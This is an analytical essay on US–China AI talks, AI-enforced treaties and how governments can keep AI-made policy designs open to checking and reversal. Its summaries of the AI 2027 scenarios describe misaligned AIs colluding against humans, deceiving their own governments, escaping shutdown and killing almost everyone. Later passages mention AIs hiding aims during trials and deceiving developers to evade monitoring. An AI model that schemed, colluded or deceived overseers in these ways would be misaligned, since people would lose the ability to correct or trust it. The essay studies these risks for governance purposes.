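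Humans are conducting the most prominent international talks on AI, and the talks have so far produced few binding commitments. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026 the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced further talks by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

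The two governments described their AI talks in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American choice of words. These differences matter little, but a treaty contains hundreds of such choices, and each government normally has people who know why they accepted each one.

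The incident channel still lacks most of what it needs to work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country alerts the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

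In early November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

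The most substantial promise became public after the talks. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The promise Bessent described would not rule this out, because an officer who approves whatever the machine proposes is still involved.

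Because the promise is unwritten, either president could abandon it at any time, and the other might not find out for years. This makes stronger methods of commitment attractive.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* describes the strongest method in the scenarios. In early 2028, the leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises that its American counterpart, Agent-5, is gathering power, as DeepCent-2 would if it could. The two AIs have different aims but agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then urges its government to arm. By 2029, both countries have swarms of tiny poison-carrying drones, new nuclear missiles, and systems for shooting down the other side's missiles.

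After a long debate in which AI assists both sides, the governments agree to end the build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The AI systems propose the central term, which is that both countries will retire their AI and replace it with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose goal will be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AI systems design the successor and its hardware together, so that each government's AI can check the other's work. The United States then ceremonially replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, under international monitoring.

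In the scenario, the compromise is real, but it is between the two AI systems, which were trying to avoid a conflict with each other. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both and has no rival. It waits unusually long before acting on those aims, and in the meantime most diseases become curable and poverty ends. People grow more confident each week that it does not betray them, until it kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

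International monitors could confirm that the new chips were in place, but they had no comparable way to confirm Consensus-1's goals, so each government relied on its own AI for that. The two AIs had agreed on the flaw in advance rather than both missing it by accident, so having an expert from each side added no protection.

*AI 2027* also treats the replacement method as a serious idea that honest governments might use. If people knew how to give a very capable AI system the goals they intended, two countries could make the terms of a treaty its goals and then move their infrastructure over to it in stages. If one side defected when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own systems that already served the treaty, as well as all of its adversary's systems. Secret data centres would also be risky, because once most of a country's systems served the treaty,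 those systems would be bound to search for them. The method would therefore work without trust or goodwill between the two countries.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the two countries become trapped. It assumes that each starts with 100 equally powerful systems, that both replace them at the same pace, and that everything else about a conflict is equal.

| Share replaced when one side defects | Systems still loyal to it | Systems against it | How far it is outnumbered |
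|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | Not at all |
| 10% | 90 | 110 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 190 | 19 to 1 |

The result depends on the two sides being about equal. If one country had 500 systems and the other 100, the larger country could defect after 30% of its systems had been replaced and still have 350 loyal systems against 250. It would keep its majority until 40% had been replaced. A weaker country would therefore want the stronger one to go first. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, similarly doubts that Agent-5 and the Chinese AI would cooperate at all, because they are so unequal and such a bargain would be hard to negotiate. The objection makes this scenario less likely, but it would not apply to two systems of similar strength.

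The method removes the need for trust by making defection hopeless, but it also makes it hopeless for a country to leave for good reasons. Suppose that a year after the replacement, voters hate how the treaty AI is running the economy. Their government has no systems of its own to carry out a withdrawal. The treaty AI would oppose a withdrawal just as it would oppose a surprise attack, unless its designers had told it to treat the two differently.

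The countries could have instructed the successor AI to stand aside if one of them chose to leave. The treaty might require it to do so a year after a parliament votes to withdraw. Most of the protection against surprise would remain, because the other side would have a year to prepare. But the departing country would have no way to enforce the clause itself, so it would have to trust the successor AI instead of the rival government. A rival government is at least a familiar adversary. Spies watch it, and elections or political rivals may eventually replace its leaders.

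### A second version, in which the deal holds

The *AI 2027* team returned to the idea in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, early 2026). In this scenario, several American companies are close competitors in the AI race, and a misaligned AI, Agent-4, escapes when its makers are about to shut it down. More than a dozen governments that fear American dominance then begin to use it. Another misaligned AI, Deep-2, has great influence in China. The United States relies on Elara-3, an AI that has the aims its developers intended.

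Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and divide up the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the public part of the deal, an arms-control treaty that restricts AI development.

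In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 replaces the AI systems that built it. Here, the three AI systems survive and build it to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division of space, much as citizens accept a government so that their neighbours can't rob them. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories need nearly a year to make chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining processors. Auditors then get devices that show whether a server is training AI, so governments can restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back online.

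The shutdown causes severe economic trouble, and in 2028 some people discuss pulling out of the treaty. This is the only time in either story that humans seriously consider leaving. Every AI system advises them to stay, and they do. The advisers come from three rival camps and appear to agree independently, but all three camps have a share in the secret deal. Staying may well have been the right choice, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 were still prepared to attack if the treaty failed. But the governments that knew only the public half of the agreement could not have judged this properly.

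The ending is much better than extinction. Consensus-1 acts as an impartial arbiter, and humanity spreads through the galaxies but gets only a quarter of what it might have had. Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's leaders and other authoritarian governments, who realise too late that their own AI advisers had betrayed them. In the scenario, world leaders allowed Consensus-1 because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was, were far less intelligent than the systems deceiving them, and had few options besides war.

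The scenario's author, identified only as Steven, tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both had problems, and he wasn't sure whether this was because of something about the world or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought the upheaval followed by a grand treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

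### A deal that people could take apart

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2026, describes the agreement they would prefer, not one they predict. The United States and China would agree to ban rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. Companies would publish how they train their models, and several countries would be allowed to catch up. People would negotiate the terms, each government would regulate its own companies, and every party could check what the others were doing.

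They think checking is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. They estimate that the equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors would check what computers are doing, which is far easier than determining a superintelligence's goals.

Plan A also includes a way out. If the deal collapsed after ten years of growth, both sides would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed, and the race would restart at a far more dangerous speed. The deal therefore provides for destroying any data centres built since the signing. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build them in a third country, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The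 United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Ending Plan A would return both countries roughly to where they started, whereas each stage of the Consensus-1 replacement takes them further from that point.

That means governments can reverse the agreement, but their societies may not be able to. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone else lives on a dividend from an AI-run economy. Destroying most of the computers behind that economy would itself be a catastrophe. Either government could force this on the other by using its kill switch, and a government unwilling to accept that destruction would be locked into the agreement even though the treaty let it leave.

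Kokotajlo thinks something like Plan A has only a 5–20% chance of happening, and that if it did happen, there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He calls it the least bad plan he knows of.

### How states leave treaties today

Ordinary treaties are much easier to leave than either version of Consensus-1. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving. A state may leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

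A serious breach by one party can also release the others. A fundamental change of circumstances can too, but courts interpret this ground very narrowly. The original circumstances must have been an essential reason for signing, and the change must radically transform what the parties still have to do.

Many treaties include an exit clause. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. Leaving can take longer when a treaty affects domestic life. Britain, for example, took almost three years to leave the European Union after giving formal notice in 2017.

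In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Since a single agreement can have dozens of members, this means states do not leave often. Helfer argued that the right to leave is useful even to states that stay. It works like insurance, making governments more willing to sign ambitious agreements, and a credible threat to leave gives an unhappy member more say in how a treaty develops.

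All these rules assume that the state can stop complying. When a government withdraws from an arms treaty, its factories can resume making the banned missile. Other countries may protest or impose sanctions, but the state's own systems do not prevent it from resuming production.

### What remains when AI runs the treaty

An AI system could interpret a treaty, monitor compliance with it, or enforce it, and each role would weaken a country's ability to leave the treaty to a different degree. Interpretation would weaken it least. If an AI arbitrator ruled that the treaty required a country to halve its fishing fleet, the government could reject the ruling and give notice of withdrawal, much as governments sometimes defy international courts today. It would still need lawyers who could judge whether the AI had interpreted the treaty fairly.

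Monitoring matters more, because a state that wants to leave a treaty because another state broke it needs evidence of the violation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each watched the other with its own satellites, and the arms agreements of 1972 forbade interference with those satellites. If both sides relied on one shared AI monitor, neither could prove a violation that the monitor failed to report. A government could still withdraw under an exit clause that requires no violation, but it might never learn that the other side had broken the treaty.

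Only enforcement by AI takes away a government's ability to leave a treaty. If an AI enforcing the treaty controlled a country's power grid and armed forces, the government would still have its legal right to withdraw under the Vienna Convention, but a valid notice of withdrawal could have no practical effect.

The law would also struggle with an AI adviser that had deceived everyone. The Convention lets a state cancel its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. In *AI 2027*, neither state deceived the other, since both were victims of their own advisers. A state may also plead that it signed because of a mistake about an essential fact, but not if it contributed to the mistake by its own conduct. A rival's lawyers could easily argue that trusting one's own AI system was such conduct. (The argument would be academic if the deceiver were already running the court.)

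### The case for letting AI negotiate

Governments can still have reason to accept AI's help with agreements, because it may find deals that people miss. Suppose two countries are arguing over fishing rights and border inspections. The first puts 80% of its concern on fishing, and the second puts 80% on inspections. Splitting each issue evenly would give both countries half of what they want, while letting each have its way on the issue it cares about more would give both 80%. Neither likes to reveal its priorities, because the other could then demand more for conceding them, so negotiators often settle for the even split.

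An AI mediator that both sides trusted with their secrets could find a better deal than they would find themselves, because it could compare every possible package. Ten issues with three possible outcomes each produce 59,049 packages, more than any delegation could discuss. The finished treaty might still be short and clear enough for human lawyers to evaluate. In that case, the parties would benefit from AI's strength in comparing options and keep all their usual ways of getting out of an agreement.

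Failure to agree can also lead to war, which is itself hard to reverse. In an invented example, two countries face a 10% chance of a catastrophic war if they do not sign a treaty. An AI-designed treaty would cut this to 2% but add a 5% chance of leaving both countries permanently under an arrangement they can't control. If that outcome is as bad as the war, signing reduces the total risk from 10% to 7%, so they should sign. If it is twice as bad, signing is equivalent to a 12% risk of war, and they should refuse. But if they could discover the problem and leave in time in half of those cases, the equivalent risk would fall to 7%, and they should sign. A working exit can therefore make a risky agreement worth signing, which is close to Helfer's point about insurance.

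The calculation depends on the estimate of the risk of war, and in both scenarios AI systems helped to create the danger that the treaty reduced. In *AI 2027*, each AI's warnings about the other country drove the arms race. In the later scenario, Agent-4 spread hostile stories about the United States until several countries were ready to bomb its data centres. By the time the treaty was proposed, the threat was real, and signing may have been the best choice left. To avoid that position, governments would have needed their own analysts to question the first warnings before either side had built the weapons.

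## Measures that keep designs open to judgement and reversal

Some safeguards help people evaluate an AI-made design, for example by trying it in a few towns first. Others help people reverse it, for example by keeping the old system in working order. A society needs both, because finding a serious flaw achieves little if nobody can withdraw the design, and people who never find the flaw won't know to withdraw it.

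Governments have mostly relied on something simpler than either, which is a rule that a person must oversee the AI.

### Putting a person in charge

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court cases. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All assumed that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the vast majority of research contradicted this.

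Some people who review an algorithm's output trust it too much, and others override it too readily. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

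The obvious fixes have also had disappointing results. Explaining recommendations sometimes made people trust wrong ones more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. But Green also mentions that people did better when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's, and that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

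His second criticism is that oversight rules make a bad system easier to adopt and shift the blame for its failures to its operators. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had chosen to use a system that by his own account was wrong 96% of the time. An official who signs an AI-drafted regulation could likewise be blamed for the AI's mistakes.

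Later research has mostly supported Green. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one programmed to be fair. In a study reported by PsyPost, teachers corrected unfairly low grades, and the gap that remained was 22% larger when the grade came from AI than when it came from a colleague. They corrected overly generous grades equally well whether AI or a colleague had given them. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. They also point to successes, such as drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger.

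These studies concern single decisions, such as a grade or a loan. Someone reviewing a whole policy has more time and can ask colleagues, but has no obvious right answer to compare it with. People could therefore be better or worse at reviewing policies than they were at making the decisions in these studies.

Green would keep human oversight but make agencies prove that it works. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. It would then test whether people could oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the algorithm's use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. None of the policies Green surveyed required tests of people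 and algorithms working together before an algorithm was adopted.

An agency could test its review of AI-drafted regulations by planting errors in sample drafts and counting how many its lawyers find. Approval by councillors looks like a weaker check, because the same AI could write the agency's justification, and councillors may be no harder to persuade than anyone else.

### Measures for evaluation

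A government can introduce a design in some places first and compare them with similar places that are still waiting for it. If rent arrears fall by 10% in towns that adopt a new housing formula and by 8% in towns that keep the old one, the formula probably explains only about two percentage points of the drop. The government can choose the first towns by lottery so that officials can't pick the ones most likely to succeed.

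Governments can test even national programmes by introducing them in some places before others. In 1997 Mexico launched a programme that paid poor rural families to send their children to school and to clinics. To evaluate it, the government selected 506 further communities. It began payments in 320 of them, chosen at random, in 1998, and in the other 186 in late 1999. Researchers could then measure the payments' effects by comparing the two groups. However, a treaty can't be tried in half a country, and a trial can't detect harm that begins after the trial ends. Ministers may also extend a popular scheme to everyone before the results arrive, which removes the comparison group.

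Outside evaluators can help if the designer has no power over them. The best evidence comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there usually chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The lesson for AI is limited to incentives, because pollution auditors already had reliable instruments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes AI auditing as a developing but still immature field, so even an honest auditor may reach the wrong conclusion for lack of a good test.

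Agencies can also insist on designs that people can read, like AlphaEvolve's short program, even when those designs perform somewhat worse. But a readable design can create false confidence, as Green's evidence on explanations suggests. A stricter rule would require reviewers to predict what the design will do in unfamiliar cases before anyone runs it. If their predictions are often wrong, they don't understand the design, even though they can read it.

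The last of these measures is to do some work regularly without AI. Suppose an office needs 100 hours to write its rules unaided and 20 hours with AI. If it writes a tenth of them unaided, it needs 10 hours for those and 18 for the rest, or 28 in total. The office gives up 8 of the 80 hours that AI would have saved, a noticeable but manageable loss.

Evidence that practice preserves judgement is thin. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, and they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising failed instruments. An office that made its lawyers type out standard clauses themselves might therefore preserve the wrong skill. The lawyers need practice in deciding what a rule should do and how it could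 go wrong, preferably on hard cases, though managers under pressure will be tempted to give them easy ones.

### Measures for reversal

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until it is repealed. The American ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But legislators can renew a law out of habit or fear. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

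A sunset clause should take effect while reversal is still worthwhile. If the cost of reversal exceeds the benefit after 2.7 years, as in the earlier invented example, a five-year clause would be too late. Before voting on renewal, legislators would also need an evaluation that did not come from the AI that produced the design.

It is easier to let a design expire when there is a working fallback. The Netherlands had largely moved to voting computers when campaigners showed in 2006 that people could tamper with them. By 2008 the government had decided to return to paper ballots and red pencils. The reversal was unusually easy because every adult can mark a piece of paper and the old method had barely changed. A fallback for a benefit formula would need current software, up-to-date legal guidance and officials who could use both. These cost money every year and seem to produce nothing, so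 they are an obvious target for budget cuts.

Rehearsing a fallback shows whether it still works. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A housing office could similarly process claims without its AI for one week a year. A written plan is weaker evidence that a fallback would work. American law requires large banks to plan how they would go through bankruptcy without a public rescue, and in 2016 regulators judged the plans of five of the eight biggest not credible.

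If an AI has hidden aims, a successful drill would be weak evidence of how it would respond to permanent removal, because a system that expected to get its position back after a week would have good reason to hand over smoothly. The drill would still show whether people could do the work, which is more often in doubt.

Buying from more than one supplier protects against a company that fails, raises its prices or refuses to cooperate. In the early 1980s IBM would not depend on Intel alone for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed AMD to make it too. The arrangement was valuable because the two firms' chips were interchangeable. An agency with two AI suppliers would be almost as stuck as with one if their systems stored cases in incompatible ways. Both suppliers might also build on the same underlying model, and even separate models could make correlated errors and recommend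 the same bad replacement.

### What waiting is worth

All these measures take time or money, and sometimes the simplest precaution is to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible decision deserves more caution than its average result suggests. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't get the valley back. Preserving the valley has extra value because the government can still decide to build the dam later, using whatever people learn in the meantime. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

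Suppose an AI-made design can never be withdrawn, and has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Adopting it now is worth 40 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), so a government that looked only at the average would adopt it.

Now suppose the government could first run a year's trial, at a cost of 10. If the trial reveals every bad case, the government adopts the design nine times in ten, and the expected value is 90 − 10, or 80. If the trial reveals only half the bad cases, a 5% chance of losing 500 remains, and the expected value falls to 55.

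| Share of bad cases the trial reveals | Value of running the trial | Compared with adopting now |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 40 better |
| Half | 55 | 15 better |
| A fifth | 40 | The same |
| None | 30 | 10 worse |

Delay helps only if people learn something from it. A pause in which nobody investigates belongs in the bottom row, as does a trial of a design from an AI system that behaves well until the trial ends. With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile only if it reveals more than a fifth of the bad cases.

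A trial must also avoid rejecting too many good designs. It loses 9 points for every 10% of them it rejects, so a trial that catches half the bad designs stops being worthwhile if it also rejects more than one in six good ones.

Being able to withdraw a design can be worth more than waiting to adopt it. If people always noticed a bad design within a year and could then withdraw it, limiting the total loss to 70 instead of 500, adopting at once would be worth 83. That is slightly better than the perfect trial, and nobody would have to wait for the benefits. This is the strongest argument for spending money on fallbacks, but it fails if the harm takes more than a year to appear.

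### What the law covers

None of the main recent AI rules in Europe and the United States requires anyone to do this for an AI-made policy. They regulate AI systems and the companies that develop them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to keeping designs open to judgement and reversal. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including some that decide who receives public benefits, and requires them to be built so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes the Act as also requiring the people in charge to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, but people who are aware of it can still be subject to it.

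The effect of human oversight requirements depends heavily on how regulators test for compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects methods to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist can confirm that a benefits officer received a warning about over-reliance, but finding out whether she catches errors requires an experiment run by researchers with considerable expertise. The experts in The Parliament Magazine want the Act to make such tests mandatory.

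The European Union has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not explicitly include drafting legislation. Article 14 could therefore cover an AI system that applied a housing formula to individual tenants, but might not cover one that invented the formula.

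In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028 each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat originally did, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

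The Act is also about sudden disasters. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must be one in which a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped control. A pension law that slowly impoverished a million people would not count. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

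One provision could still help people judge designs by requiring developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. These include cases outside tests in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agency would want to know about such deception before relying on that model's advice. State officials may share the reports with other authorities, but the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. Latham & Watkins (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers.

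The newest commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary and carries no penalties. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

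| Rule | Who has to act | What gets checked | Does it cover AI-made designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Whether people can understand, override and stop the system | No, though it covers some systems that apply a design to individuals |
| Illinois audits, from January 2028 | The largest developers | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | No |
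| White House accord, since September 2026 | Six companies that volunteered | Whether the company's controls on its models work | No |

A company could comply fully with the accord while a government used its model to write a disastrous pension law. Better control of models would still make the designs they produce safer, especially by making hidden aims less likely. But the rules don't cover the designs themselves, which are left to older law. American courts can already review whether an AI-drafted regulation reflects reasoned decision-making, and that requirement addresses the substance of a design more directly than any of the three newer measures.

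### Research on stopping AI and coping without it

The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider the most urgent technical research on AI safety. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. Casper and Mindermann added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Societal resilience includes monitoring AI across society, preparing for failures and responding to them.

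A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing their risks. The main report also recommends ways to monitor an agent and intervene while it is running. Reversal requires the ability to interrupt an AI system, but it also requires a working fallback. If an official stops the program that calculates housing benefit and there is no other way to calculate it, tenants will not have the money for their rent.

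The consensus excludes AI policy research, so it does not examine sunset clauses or training for officials. It does propose real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual release like a new medicine's. The same approach would suit many public policies. The consensus also recommends research on how to verify, without exposing secrets, that companies and states keep their promises, which would help with treaties. Casper and Mindermann add that many recent incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, so better science will achieve little unless developers have stronger reasons to use it.

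### What the safeguards cost

Delay harms people who would have benefited from a design. In the example above, the loss from a year's trial was 10. If the design were a treatment programme that saved many lives each year, the loss could easily exceed 50, and even a perfect trial would then be worse than adopting the programme at once. A staged introduction reduces this loss because some regions benefit immediately, but the others have to be told that they are waiting because they lost a lottery.

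Competition may also make safeguards hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't, and a ministry could likewise argue that strict oversight would put its country behind a neighbour. But a country that spends an extra year testing its pension formula loses little to its neighbours, whereas a company that tests trading software for a year may lose its customers. Safeguards are therefore probably easiest to keep in domestic policy and hardest in defence and industry, where competitors would need to accept the same limits.

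The most awkward problem is that the safeguards may themselves depend on AI. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight. An agency could adopt every measure here and still have AI choose the comparison towns, write the sunset review and maintain the fallback. It would then rely entirely on the AI designer to assess its own design, despite having all the right procedures.

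People who can't check everything an AI approves can still check some of it themselves. Suppose AI approves 1,000 rules a year and officials re-examine 50 at random without its help. If 5% of the approved rules have serious flaws, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one rule in the thousand is flawed, the chance is 5%. A small team that can still assess rules itself could therefore find out that its AI checker was often wrong, but it would probably miss a single dangerous flaw.
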